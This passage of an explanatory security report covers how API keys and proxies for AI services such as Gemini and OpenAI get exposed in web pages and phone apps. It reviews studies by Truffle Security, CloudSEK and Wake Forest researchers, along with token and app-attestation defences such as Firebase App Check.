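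Ibrahim and colleagues also want model providers to offer mobile developers a kit that accepts only the user's question from the phone. Firebase's server prompt templates, released later that year, partly do this.

Their remaining suggestion is to make apps harder to alter, but only in addition to the other measures, because it leaves the underlying weakness in place. Some of the 16 repaired apps had taken this step. Others had removed a built-in key, which prevents strangers from copying it out of the app's code but doesn't by itself set a limit on the server.

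## API keys in app packages and web pages

A developer who builds an API key into an app or web page publishes that key, because everyone who installs the app or visits the page gets a copy. The security company CloudSEK reports in *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* that anyone can download an Android app's package and that finding a key in it takes little skill.

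Removing the key from the next version leaves it in the copies already published. Old packages stay on phones and download sites, and web archives keep old pages, so the developer also has to revoke the key.

### Publishable keys and secret keys

Some keys are meant to be public. A publishable key identifies the customer account a request belongs to, so that the service can count and bill the request, and gives its holder little power beyond that. A secret key is proof of authority, so anyone who holds it can do everything the account's owner allowed that key to do, such as reading stored files or spending money.

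The payment company Stripe issues both publishable and secret keys and starts them with different letters so that developers can tell them apart, but people still mix them up. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) quotes a company whose customers had typed secret Stripe keys into a field for publishable ones, which put the secret keys on public web pages.

Google used the same format for API keys that can be public and keys that must stay secret. *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, a guide from Abbi Labs, a company that scans websites for leaked keys, describes three of them. A Firebase key only identifies the developer's project, and other rules protect the data. A Google Maps key has to be in the page for the map to load. A Gemini key is a secret, and Google tells developers to treat it like a password.

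Even publishable keys carry risk, since a stranger who copies a Maps key may be able to load maps at the owner's expense. Some developers accept this kind of risk. One company told Demir and colleagues that it deliberately published an Amazon key that could only add data to a single stream. It argued that a proxy would cost more without making the stream much safer, because a stranger could submit junk data either way.

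That argument is reasonable for a key with one narrow, cheap use, but it doesn't apply to language models. Generating text costs money, so even a key that can only generate text lets its holder run up charges. Developers can also misjudge how narrow a key is. Several developers who told Demir and colleagues that their published keys were harmless had not realised how much the keys allowed.

### How Maps keys came to work with Gemini

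Joe Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, published by the security company Truffle Security in February 2026, traces a large leak of Gemini access to advice Google had given for over a decade. Google told developers in its Firebase security checklist that API keys were not secrets, and in its Maps instructions it told them to paste a key into a page's code. This made sense at the time, because Google used the keys mainly to identify which Google Cloud project to bill. A project groups a customer's services, keys and charges.

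In Leon's example, a developer creates a Maps key and puts it on the company's website, as Google instructs. Three years later, a colleague turns on Gemini in the same project to try out an internal prototype. Gemini now accepts the old Maps key, although nobody has changed it, and Google warns neither of them. Anyone who copies the key from the website can run up the company's Gemini bill, use up its quota so that its AI features stop working, or read files it has stored with Gemini.

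This happened because new keys were unrestricted by default. Each key worked with every service in its project, including services that someone turned on years later. Google let owners restrict their keys and warned them about unauthorised use when they created one. Leon still considers this a flaw in Google's design, because the key was harmless when the developer published it and became powerful afterwards. That seems right, especially since the colleague who turned on Gemini may not have known that the Maps key existed.

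Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies, recruitment firms and Google. The Gemini API accepted one of Google's keys, which had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the API existed, on a page that didn't use AI.

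That Google key is the only one whose purpose Leon describes checking. Developers may therefore have put some of the 2,863 keys on pages in order to call Gemini. Those keys were just as exposed, but not because Google changed its rules.

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. On 1 December, Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own websites, and the next day Google reclassified the report from "Customer Issue" to "Bug", raised its severity and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December, Google had begun to block the exposed keys from Gemini. In January, it classified the flaw as a privilege escalation, which lets someone gain more access than they should have. Google was still working on the underlying cause in February, when Truffle Security's 90-day wait before publication ended.

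### The repair and the September deadline

On 7 May 2026, Google began blocking unrestricted Gemini keys that had long gone unused. Since 28 May, any new key from Google AI Studio, the company's website for Gemini developers, has been a new type called an "auth key". On 19 June, according to a notice from Google, Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys altogether. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) adds that Google Cloud's console now requires at least one restriction on every new key. By then, developers had reported bills of $10,000 to $1 million from stolen keys.

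Google's *Using Gemini API keys* distinguishes standard keys from auth keys. A standard key identifies the project to charge but not the caller. An auth key belongs to a service account, so the developer can decide what that account may do. By default, an auth key works only with Gemini, and Google says it quickly blocks auth keys that its systems detect as leaked.

An auth key identifies the developer, though. If the homework helper's developer built one into the app, every child would use the developer's identity, and so would a stranger who copied the key.

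The June change stopped the sequence Leon described. An unrestricted Maps key no longer works with Gemini, even if someone turns Gemini on in the same project. Some owners struggled to comply because they couldn't find the affected keys. In *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, a post on Google's developer forum, the owner of several projects had checked the keys in all of them after receiving Google's warning and still couldn't tell which one was affected.

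Google planned to finish the change by refusing all standard keys for Gemini in September 2026, but it seems to have missed that deadline. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, still includes the September cutoff on 16 September, but its 26 September entry records that Google had removed the notice. Abbi Labs' guide, last updated on 29 November, says Gemini refuses unrestricted standard keys and mentions no wider ban. Google doesn't appear to have announced a new date. Neither site reports testing a restricted standard key, but Google would have had little reason to delete the warning if it had just cut those keys off.

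The delay matters for keys that a developer has explicitly allowed to use both a public service and Gemini. Google says that standard keys with explicit restrictions continue to work, and a list that names Maps and Gemini counts as a restriction. Abbi Labs describes how a key can end up with both permissions in apps built with AI coding tools. The Firebase key is already in the app's code, so the tool reuses it for a new Gemini feature and adds Gemini to the services the key can use. The developer then has a public key that can incur Gemini charges, and the June change doesn't affect it.

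### Working keys on ten million websites

Google's keys are unusual because many were safe to publish at first. Demir and colleagues looked for keys that were sensitive from the start. They used the HTTP Archive, a project that loads popular websites in a browser and records everything the browser downloads. Their data covers the home pages of roughly ten million sites in September 2025.

The researchers searched these recordings for text in the format of known keys and found about 2 million candidates for 14 services, including cloud storage, payments and messaging. They tested the candidates by sending harmless requests to the services, and 1,748 worked. Of the companies behind these services, only OpenAI mainly sells AI models. The researchers found 181 working OpenAI keys on 256 sites.

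Most of the 2 million candidates were never keys, because some services use key formats that match many other strings. OpenAI's format is more distinctive. Of the 1,037 OpenAI candidates, 856 didn't work, and the researchers attribute such failures mainly to keys that had already been revoked or replaced. They don't know whether OpenAI or the developers did this, but the failures suggest that many more sites had published an OpenAI key at some point than the 256 with a working one.

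About 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript, the language that web pages run in the browser. Of these, 62% appeared only in bundles, the combined files that a build tool produces for a site's release. Developers often correctly keep the key in a separate settings file and put only a reference to it in the code. The build tool then replaces the reference with the key itself in a file that every visitor downloads.

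Several popular build tools guard against this by passing a setting to the browser only if its name starts with a particular label, such as one containing the word "public". Some add-ons override this rule, and developers make mistakes with it. One developer accidentally gave a private key a public name. Another relied on the naming rule and assumed that the build would leave out any settings the page didn't use. Searching the developer's source code would miss such keys, because they appear only in the finished bundle.

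Demir and colleagues criticise an earlier Truffle Security report, published in 2025 and also by Leon, about 12,000 live keys and passwords in the training data of the AI company DeepSeek. They object that it searched a static archive, which misses keys that load after the initial page, and that it didn't separate sensitive keys from those that are safe to publish. The first criticism probably also applies to the Google key report, which drew on the same archive, so its count of 2,863 may be too low. The second applies less, because the Google report counted keys that gave access to Gemini.

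#### How long the keys stayed up

The researchers searched older recordings for the working keys and found that they had been public for 12 months on average and five years in the longest case. This average covers only keys that still worked in September 2025. A key that its owner removed after a week was unlikely to be in the sample, so the typical exposure may be a good deal shorter. However, the keys in the sample were still public when the measurement ended, so their total exposure will be longer than measured. OpenAI's keys had shorter exposures than most, partly because the researchers counted its service as starting only in late 2022.

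The researchers then sent the owners 9,746 emails, more than half of which bounced. With extra work, they reached about 1,700 sites. Within two weeks, the number of exposed keys fell by about half, from 1,405 to 706. Without a warning, only about 10% disappeared in a month. Exposed OpenAI keys fell fastest, by 71%.

Owners revoked keys much less often. The number of keys that still worked fell by 26% in the same two weeks, from 1,175 to 865. (The starting figures differ, probably because three services blocked the researchers' checks.) Many owners had evidently removed the key from the page but left it active, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. After six months, 660 keys still worked, more than half of those the researchers had been able to check. By then the number of exposed keys had risen again, to 1,019, and Demir and colleagues think this rise was mostly accidental.

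Seventy owners or their staff wrote back, and 39 said they hadn't known about the exposure. The replies come from a small and probably conscientious minority, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often each cause occurs.

### Google keys in Android apps

Two security companies searched Android apps for Google keys soon after Leon's report. They reached very different totals because they counted different things.

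Quokka's *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access* describes a search of 250,000 apps. The search found a Google key in 39.5% of them, and more than 35,000 different keys in total. Quokka doesn't report testing whether any of the keys worked with Gemini.

CloudSEK searched the 10,000 most-installed Android apps and tested whether the keys it found worked on Gemini. It reports 32 working keys in 22 apps, although its published table lists 31 keys in 21 apps. One of the apps was Google's payment app for shops in India. The table below compares these searches with the two web studies.

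| Study | What it searched | What it counted | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leon | A public archive of web pages | 2,863 Google keys | Whether Gemini accepted the key |
| Demir and colleagues | Home pages of about 10 million websites | 1,748 keys for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI | Whether the service accepted the key |
| CloudSEK | The 10,000 Android apps with the most installs | 32 Google keys in 22 apps | Whether Gemini accepted the key and held stored files |
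| Quokka | 250,000 Android apps | More than 35,000 Google keys | No test reported |

Quokka found a Google key in about two apps in five, while CloudSEK found one that worked with Gemini in about one app in 450. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the great majority of Google keys in Android apps don't give access to Gemini. Many are probably the ordinary Maps and Firebase keys that Google told developers to include. Quokka's figure measures how widely developers followed that advice, and its headline goes beyond what its search found. Even if every key had worked with Gemini, the total would have been about 99,000 apps (39.5% of 250,000).

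CloudSEK's test provides much better evidence, but its claim about the scale of the problem also needs care. CloudSEK notes that the 22 apps have more than 500 million users between them, but the keys gave no access to stored files from most of those users. Of the 32 keys, 31 led to empty file stores. The other key, from the English-learning app ELSA Speak, gave access to a list of stored audio files, which CloudSEK believes were recordings of learners practising their pronunciation. For the other apps, the immediate risk was that someone could run up the developer's bill or use up its quota.

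Neither count shows how many keys a thief had used. Both leave out keys that an app downloads while running and keys for other AI providers, such as those that Ibrahim and colleagues found in Android code. Both are also out of date, because in June Gemini began refusing any of those keys that were still unrestricted. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* dates Quokka's report to 27 February 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google API Keys Quietly Gain Access to Gemini on Android Devices* dates CloudSEK's to 8 April.

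### Restricting a key

Google lets owners restrict a key in two ways, as Yankulin explains in *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*. API restrictions list the services that the key works with. Application restrictions list the websites, internet addresses, iPhone apps or Android apps that can use it.

API restrictions are reliable because Google checks them on its own servers without relying on information from the client. If the homework helper shows a map of local libraries, the developer can limit its Maps key to Maps, and the phone's owner then cannot use that key with Gemini. Yankulin also recommends creating each key in a project used for nothing else, so that nobody extends the key's access by turning on another service there.

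Google requires every new key to have a restriction, but a restricted key can still give access to many services. Yankulin found that a key created through Firebase worked with 24, including one for administering databases, and most developers who only host a website there would not need most of them.

Application restrictions are weaker for a key inside an app or web page. Google enforces a website restriction by checking the web address that the request gives as its origin. Abbi Labs warns that a script can fake this address. An ordinary browser sends the real one, so the restriction does stop other websites from using the key in their own pages. The details that identify a phone app probably offer similar protection, since they also arrive in a request that the phone's owner controls. Restricting a key to an IP address is more useful, but it suits a server with a fixed address, not thousands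 of phones.

Suppose the homework helper's developer builds a Gemini key into the app and applies both restrictions. The API restriction stops a thief from using the key for other Google services, but the thief can still spend the developer's money on Gemini. The application restriction may deter a casual thief, but someone who imitates the app's requests could get past it.

### Rotation and leak blocking

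Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one and then disabling the old one, which makes every stolen copy useless. Yankulin suggests doing this regularly, but warns that disabling a key still in use can break an app. A developer who keeps the key on a server only has to change it in one or two places. If the key is inside the homework helper, every child who hasn't updated the app loses the AI feature when the old key is disabled. The new version also contains the new key, which strangers can copy just as easily.

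Google's advice on what to do after a key is stolen is inconsistent. Yankulin, who works for Google, compares a stolen key to a stolen credit card and says to delete it first, since the owner can restore it within 30 days. Google's guide to Gemini keys tells developers to switch to a new key before disabling the old one, so that the app keeps working. Switching may take only a few minutes on a server, but waiting for most people to update a phone app could take weeks, and the thief could keep spending until the old key is disabled. If a key can be used to spend money, it makes more sense to disable it first and accept the interruption.

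Google now searches for leaked keys and blocks those it finds from using Gemini, which should help the many owners who don't know their key is public. But Google doesn't say in its guide where it looks or how long a block takes, and a thief may find the key first. Blocking a key inside an app also turns off the AI feature for everyone who uses the app.

In the study by Demir and colleagues, one developer admitted scrambling their keys to keep leak scanners from flagging them. About a third of the exposed keys in the study were encoded, usually in a way that is easy to reverse. Such encoding may hide a key from a provider trying to protect it, but it won't stop an attacker who looks closely at the app.

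Demir and colleagues recommend that developers scan the finished bundle as well as the source code, and stop the release if a key turns up. This would catch many accidental leaks, which made up 31 of the cases that owners explained. In another 13 cases, the page needed the key to work, so a scan would only have found a key the developer had put there on purpose. Sites like these need a proxy to hold the key.

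## Proxies that hide the key but accept anyone

Moving the key to a proxy, as OpenAI advises, stops strangers from copying it out of the app. But OpenAI's key-safety guide doesn't cover how the proxy should decide whose requests to accept. If the proxy accepts every request, a stranger can use the key without seeing it.

### What an open proxy lets in

Suppose the homework helper's developer moves the key to a proxy and changes nothing else. The app now sends the child's question, the system prompt, the model name and the settings to the proxy, which attaches the key and forwards everything to the provider. Any other program that sends a similar request to the same address also gets an answer, and the developer pays for it.

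This moves the trust boundary to the proxy, which is now the first server to receive requests from the phone and so has to check them. The provider can't check them because every request arrives from the developer's server with a valid key.

Protections against key theft don't secure an open proxy either. OpenAI lets customers limit API access to approved IP addresses, which stops a thief from using a stolen key elsewhere, but an open proxy forwards strangers' requests from an approved address. Scanning for leaked keys doesn't detect the problem because the proxy keeps the key hidden.

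OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but doesn't require, that developers label requests with a stable identifier for each user. An open proxy can't reliably tell its callers apart, so it has no useful identifier to send. A stranger's abuse then looks to OpenAI like the developer's own traffic.

A spending limit still works. OpenAI can block requests once an account reaches its monthly limit, although the bill may go slightly over. The block also stops legitimate requests, so a stranger could use up the month's budget and leave the children without a homework helper.

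If the proxy forwards the system prompt and model name sent by the app, a stranger can replace them and use a general-purpose model for free. If the proxy sets them itself, the stranger gets only schoolwork answers from a cheap model, unless a jailbreak works, but can still request thousands of them.

### The Wake Forest study

Gao and colleagues measured how often this happens in iPhone apps. The study's leader was an undergraduate at Wake Forest University, according to Roberts (2026) in *Developers beware*. The team found 5,619 AI-related apps in the US App Store in October 2025 and randomly sampled 1,092. Six students then tried the sampled apps on their own phones, with two checking each app.

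They excluded 648 apps. Of these, 318 had a barrier such as a required payment, an invitation code or a request for the user's own API key. Another 222 had no AI feature that the students could find, and 108 wouldn't download or start. That left 444 apps with an AI feature to test.

The researchers sent a test question through each app, examined what the app transmitted, and tried the same access outside the app. This worked for 282 apps.

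| What the app sent | Where the request went | Apps | The study's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's key, in readable form | The provider | 54 | Full |
| No credential | A proxy | 92 | Full |
| An access token | A proxy in 130 apps, an AI company's own service in 6 | 136 | Limited |

In 222 of the 282 apps, developers kept the provider's key on a server between the phone and the provider, as OpenAI recommends, but 92 of these apps let anyone use that server. The lead author told Roberts that developers "don't have security in mind" when they add AI to their apps. That may describe the developers of the 54 apps that sent a plain key, but the developers of the 222 had taken a step to protect theirs.

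OpenAI issued 42 of the 54 plain keys, and Google issued seven. In 28 of the 54 apps, the same request also exposed the system prompt.

Gao and colleagues rate exploitability as "full" when an outsider needs no further credential, and "limited" when the outsider can do only what the proxy allows, and only until the token expires. The labels are rough because, as the researchers acknowledge, an open proxy also restricts its callers to what it offers. It may offer only one model, while a plain key works with any model the account can use.

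Some open proxies probably gave callers almost as much access as a key would have. The researchers describe a small chat app whose proxy received the model name, the system prompt and the length limit from the phone. The developer had correctly put the OpenAI key on the server, but the server required no credential from callers.

To avoid running up bills, the researchers sent only one short request for each credential or proxy, so their test couldn't detect a limit that applies only after several questions.

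### How common the problem is

Gao and colleagues report that 282 of the 444 testable apps (64%) exposed credentials. That is 26% of all 1,092 apps sampled.

The rate for apps with AI features seems likely to fall between 32% and 64%. The lower figure, 282 of 870, leaves out the 222 apps in the larger sample in which the students found no AI feature, but it counts every app they couldn't test as safe. The 64% figure would apply to the whole group only if the untested apps were as vulnerable as the tested ones, and apps that demand payment at once may well have better-protected servers.

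The study's rates for each type of app are harder to use because they have a different base from the overall rate of 64%. The highest is 47%, for health and fitness, and an overall rate can't exceed every category's rate if they share a base. The category rates are probably shares of all sampled apps. The researchers found no cases in finance or medicine, but those categories had only five and ten apps, respectively.

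Most of the vulnerable apps were small. Half had 16 or fewer user ratings, although 15% had more than 1,000, and one had over 2.3 million.

*Your Key is Mine*, an earlier conference poster by some of the same researchers (Gao, Wang and Zhang), reports a similar percentage, but only by coincidence. It found problems in 52 of 203 apps, or 25.6%. Of these, 34 required no authentication and 18 had a built-in key. The poster didn't count reusable access tokens, and without them, 146 of 444 apps in the later study were vulnerable, or 33%. In both samples, open access was more common than exposed keys.

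Open proxies also occur outside phone apps. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan by the security company Wiz of 3,074 public installations of LiteLLM, a free program that many organisations use as a ready-made proxy to AI providers. Of these, 9.6% accepted a well-known default key or required no key. In the iPhone study, 92 of the 355 apps that used a proxy (26%) had an open one. The comparison is loose because the two groups serve different purposes, but organisations large enough to run a central AI gateway evidently make this mistake too.

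### How an access token should work

A proxy can block strangers by requiring an access token. In the homework helper, the child would sign in, perhaps anonymously, and a sign-in service would issue a token to the app. The app would attach the token to every question, and the proxy would check it before forwarding the question.

If the token is a JWT, it contains statements called claims and normally a signature. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015), the technical standard for the format, defines claims for who issued the token, whom it is about, which service should accept it and when it expires. The phone's owner can usually read these claims but can't change them without invalidating the signature.

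The signature protects the developer only if the proxy checks it. Google's *Verify ID Tokens* sets out what a developer's server should confirm about a token from Firebase's sign-in service:

- The expiry time is in the future, and the times of issue and sign-in are in the past.
- The issuer is Google's sign-in service for this developer's project.
- The intended recipient is the same project, so a token from someone else's app doesn't work.
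- The token names a user.
- The signature matches one of Google's published keys.

Google's server software includes a function that verifies these tokens. Once a token passes, the server can rely on the user's identity in it, so the homework helper's proxy can count each child's 20 questions. The proxy has to repeat the check on every request because the token may have expired since the last one.

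Expiry matters because these are usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for using such tokens, requires a limited lifetime and recommends an hour or less. Android Developers also describes one hour as typical.

The JWT standard (Jones) makes the expiry claim optional, although a server that processes the claim must refuse the token after the expiry time. A developer can therefore issue a valid JWT that never expires, and a proxy that checks only the format and signature will accept it indefinitely.

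An alternative is to tie a token to one client. IDPro, a professional association for digital identity workers, describes doing this cryptographically. A thief who copied only the token couldn't use it elsewhere. Binding gives less protection against the phone's owner, who also controls the client.

Short token lifetimes have the same weakness. They limit how long a thief can use a copied token, but the phone's owner can open the app and get a new one.

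This makes the 136 token cases hard to interpret. The researchers reused tokens that the apps had obtained on the testers' own phones. A server that followed every rule above would accept such a token until it expired, so the sign-in systems in some of the 136 apps may have worked as designed. Users of those apps could still send questions from outside the app, and the harm depends on what the server limits, which the study didn't measure. The 146 apps with a plain key or an open proxy are therefore much firmer evidence of a fault.

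### Tokens that kept working

Some of the token systems were broken. When Gao and colleagues retried the 136 tokens after 90 days, 30 still worked. The researchers examined each to find out why.

| Reason the token still worked | Apps |
|---|---|
| It was a fixed token with no expiry | 13 |
| It was a JWT with a lifetime of at least 100 days | 6 |
| The server accepted it after its expiry time | 5 |
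| It was a JWT with no expiry claim | 5 |
| It was listed as a short-lived token for a user's session | 1 |

The 13 fixed tokens were called access tokens but worked like API keys, except that they gave access to the developer's proxy rather than the provider. The paper doesn't explain the last case in the table.

One of the long-lived tokens came from an app with more than 100,000 ratings. Its developer had signed it properly but set it to expire in 2125, a hundred years after it was issued. The developer may have wanted to avoid signing users out, but a better way to do that is for the app to fetch new short-lived tokens in the background.

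In another app, the developer had set tokens to expire after a sensible one hour, but the proxy still accepted one 128 days after it expired. The sign-in service had issued the token with the correct expiry time, and the proxy didn't enforce it. A proxy that ignores the expiry time may also skip other checks, and one that skipped them all would accept a made-up token from anyone. The researchers don't report testing for that. Developers can catch the expiry fault by sending their own proxy an expired token and confirming that it refuses it.

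### What changed after 90 days

Gao and colleagues contacted the developers of all 282 apps through the App Store, explained the problem and suggested fixes. Ninety days later, they sent the original requests again.

| Result after 90 days | Plain key or open proxy | Access token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still worked | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| Server refused access | 27 | 51 | 78 |
| Server couldn't be reached | 47 | 36 | 83 |
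| Too many requests | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Other server error | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| All apps | 146 | 136 | 282 |

The study's abstract says that 28% of the apps had fixed the problem and that 72% "remained exploitable". The table doesn't support the 72% figure, which counts every app whose server didn't explicitly refuse access, including 83 with no reachable server. The researchers could still use 66 apps, or 23%.

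The 28% figure overstates the repair rate. It counts all 78 refusals, but in 51 of them the server rejected a token that had since expired, which it would have done even if the developer had never read the researchers' message. The repeat test also can't show whether a new token from the same app would have worked.

The remaining 27 apps, about 10% of the total, had clearly changed. In 15, the plain key no longer worked, and in 12, the proxy now required authentication.

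Even some of the 15 may not be the developers' work. Twelve of the keys were for OpenAI, which says it immediately disables any key it finds leaked in an app-store app. The researchers also retried only the old request, so a developer who revoked the old key and put a new one in the next version would count as having fixed the problem.

It is also unclear why some servers became unreachable. Some developers may have shut theirs down because of the warning, as the researchers suggest, but small apps often disappear anyway. In the original tests, before the researchers had warned anyone, 66 of the 421 apps that had seemed to expose access had servers that no longer ran.

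Fifteen of the plain keys had stopped working and at most five still worked, while 12 of the open proxies had added authentication and 31 were still open, including the small chat app's. The rest gave no clear result. Open proxies thus seem harder to repair than exposed keys, even though developers who set them up are following better advice.

Gao and colleagues think this is because fixing an open proxy requires a structural change. The owner of a leaked key can revoke it in minutes, but an open proxy has no credential to revoke. The homework helper's developer would have to add a sign-in system, make the proxy check tokens and release an app update that sends them. As when replacing a built-in key, the developer would also have to cut off children who hadn't updated the app, or leave the proxy open until most of them had. Requiring tokens from the start is much easier.

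### Apps that resisted inspection

Some developers harden their apps to stop outsiders from seeing what the apps send. Gao and colleagues found such measures in 143 of the 444 apps (32%). The researchers got past them in 58 apps and failed in 85.

The researchers defeated only three of the 43 apps that combined several measures (7%), compared with 55 of the 100 that relied on a single measure.

Much of that difference comes from one weak but popular measure, which was the only protection in 59 apps and failed in 48 of them. The other single measures failed in seven of 41 apps, or 17%. Nearly all the combinations included the weak measure alongside a stronger one, so developers may have gained more from choosing a better measure than from adding layers. With so few failures in either group, the difference between 17% and 7% could also be due to chance.

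The 85 apps withstood only the study's routine procedure. The researchers examined traffic but didn't take the apps apart, which a determined attacker might do. They also couldn't see whether the servers behind the apps required any authentication. Some of the 85 may have had open proxies, so the researchers consider their count of vulnerable apps a minimum.

Hardening the app makes an open proxy harder to find and use. For a small app with little to steal, that may be enough to deter casual abusers. But the proxy still accepts requests from anyone who works out how to call it, and the first person to do so can tell others, who can then call it without using the app.

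Requiring a valid token on every request is a more direct fix, since the proxy can then refuse callers who have none and limit those who do. However, a token identifies only the account, not the program sending the request. If a teenager signs in to the homework helper and uses the token in their own program, the proxy receives the same token the real app would send. Android Developers suggests also checking the app itself, which is the purpose of attestation.

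## Checking that a request comes from the genuine app

Attestation relies on evidence from outside the app, usually from the company behind the phone's operating system or app store. A message from the app itself isn't enough, because a modified copy could send the same message. A server that checks the outside evidence can refuse a program that imitates the homework helper, even when the program has a valid access token from a real account.

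Developers can build this check themselves or use Firebase App Check, which works with several attestation services. App Check can protect Firebase AI Logic or a proxy that the developer runs. Firebase describes it as complementary to sign-in, which identifies users and protects them, while App Check tests the app or device and protects the developer.

### How App Check works with Firebase AI Logic

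If the homework helper uses Firebase AI Logic with App Check, a child's first question involves these steps:

1. The app asks an attestation service for evidence about itself, the device or both. On an iPhone, the service could be Apple's App Attest.
2. The app sends the evidence to Firebase's App Check server, which compares it with the details the developer registered for the app.
3. If the evidence is valid, the server issues an App Check token with an expiry time, and the app stores the token.
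4. The app attaches the token to the request that contains the child's question.
5. The Firebase AI Logic gateway checks the token. If it is valid, the gateway forwards the question to Gemini, and otherwise it rejects the request.

The gateway also rejects requests from any app or platform that the developer hasn't authorised. It does this before the request reaches Gemini, so the developer doesn't pay for an answer.

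The token can't be more reliable than the evidence from the first step. Firebase acknowledges that App Check depends on the strength of the attestation services and prevents "some, but not all" kinds of abuse.

### What each attestation service vouches for

#### Apple's App Attest and DeviceCheck

App Attest uses a cryptographic key that the phone's owner can't normally copy. According to Apple's *DCAppAttestService*, the app creates the key in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the device's hardware. Before the app asks Apple to certify the key, the server that will rely on it sends a random, one-time challenge. Apple examines data about the device and returns an attestation that includes the challenge, so an old attestation won't work.

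The attestation shows that the key came from genuine Apple hardware. It also identifies the app by combining the developer's team identifier with the app's own identifier. Someone who modifies the homework helper has to re-sign the altered copy before it will run. If they sign it under another team's identity, the combined identifier won't match the one the server expects.

The app can then use the certified key to sign individual requests. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* explains that this signature, which Apple calls an assertion, covers the content of the request. A counter goes up with every signature, and the server should refuse a request if the counter hasn't risen since the previous request. The device signs requests without contacting Apple.

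In iOS 27, Apple began including the app's version and distribution method in the evidence. A server meant for App Store copies can now detect a test build.

App Attest is weaker if someone has altered the operating system. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* says that a modified app can't create valid signatures on an unmodified device, but that an attacker who changes the operating system might get around this. Apple considers such an attack difficult and unlikely to cause widespread fraud, but warns that one compromised device could supply signatures to many modified copies of an app on other devices.

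To help detect this, Apple gives developers' servers an approximate count of the keys an app has had certified on a device in the past 30 days. The count should be low. It also rises when an honest user reinstalls the app or restores the phone from a backup, so Apple advises developers to investigate a sudden increase rather than block the user.

DeviceCheck is an older and simpler service. As Apple's *DeviceCheck* explains, a developer's server can use it to confirm that a token came from the developer's app on an Apple device. The server can also store two bits of data about each device with Apple, enough for two yes-or-no facts. Apple suggests, for example, recording that a device has already had a promotional offer. The homework helper's developer could use a bit to stop a child from getting a second free trial by reinstalling the app, but two bits aren't enough to count 20 questions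 a day.

#### Google's Play Integrity

Play Integrity gives a developer's server several verdicts about an Android app and the device it runs on. The table summarises the main ones from Android Developers' *Integrity verdicts*. The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system.

| Verdict | What it tells the server |
|---|---|
| Recognised app | The app and its signing certificate match a version that Google Play distributes |
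| Licensed user | The user installed or updated the app from Google Play |
| Basic device integrity | The device passes basic checks, but its bootloader may be unlocked and Google may not have certified it |
| Device integrity | Google has certified this type of device, and on Android 13 or later the hardware confirms a locked bootloader and a certified operating system from the manufacturer |
| Strong device integrity | The same, plus a security update within the past year on Android 13 or later |

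According to Firebase, App Check by default requires a recognised app but doesn't require a licence or explicitly check the device. It still gets some indirect evidence about the device, because Google doesn't evaluate, and so can't recognise, an app on a device that isn't trustworthy enough.

The right settings depend on where people get the app. For an app available only on Google Play, Firebase recommends requiring both the "recognised" verdict and the licence. An app available only from other sources can't get the "recognised" verdict, so Firebase recommends dropping both requirements and checking for device integrity instead.

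Developers who want Play Integrity's other signals must build their own connection to it. One signal, device recall, is in beta. It stores three bits about a device, which the developer can still read after the user reinstalls the app. Another signal shows whether an app on the phone has permission to control the device, which could reveal a program that operates the genuine homework helper automatically.

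Android Developers says that apps using Play's integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Developers who chose these features may also have taken other precautions, so the figure doesn't show how much an average app would gain by adding Play Integrity.

#### reCAPTCHA Enterprise

For websites, App Check's built-in option is reCAPTCHA Enterprise, Google's service for detecting bots and fraud. Firebase uses the invisible version, so a child never has to solve a picture puzzle. Developers can also use reCAPTCHA Enterprise in iPhone and Android apps.

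reCAPTCHA Enterprise scores an interaction from 0.0, for high risk, to 1.0, for low risk. App Check rejects anything below the developer's threshold, which Firebase recommends leaving at 0.5 for most apps. A threshold of 0.0 turns the protection off, while 1.0 may shut out legitimate users. Projects on Firebase's free plan get only four possible scores (0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9), so at the recommended threshold the first two fail and the others pass.

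The score estimates how likely the interaction is to be abusive. It doesn't certify the device or show that the page's code is unmodified. A patient person with an ordinary browser may well score high enough to pass, even if they plan to misuse the homework helper.

### Reusable and single-use tokens

By default, App Check issues session tokens, which the app can attach to any number of requests until they expire. Firebase's *Enable App Check enforcement* says developers can set a token lifetime of 30 minutes to seven days. The default is one hour, and the app normally gets a new token about halfway through the current one's lifetime.

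Anyone who copies a session token can use it. In September 2025, Firebase (2025) announced limited-use tokens that last only five minutes. Replay protection, which Firebase introduced for AI Logic in May 2026, makes these tokens single-use. When a developer enforces this protection, the app gets a new token for every request, and the gateway rejects any token it has already accepted.

The table shows what a stranger could do with a fresh token copied from the homework helper, assuming the gateway treats the stranger as one user and applies its default limit of 100 requests a minute.

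| Type of token | How long it works | Most requests the stranger could send |
|---|---|---|
| Session token, longest lifetime | 7 days | 1,008,000 |
| Session token, default lifetime | 1 hour | 6,000 |
| Session token, shortest lifetime | 30 minutes | 3,000 |
| Limited-use token without replay protection | 5 minutes | 500 |
| Limited-use token with replay protection | Until someone uses it, or 5 minutes | 1, or none if the app uses it first |

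Most of the improvement comes from avoiding the longest token lifetime. Keeping the one-hour default instead of choosing seven days cuts the possible damage from one stolen token by more than 99%, and the child probably won't notice a difference.

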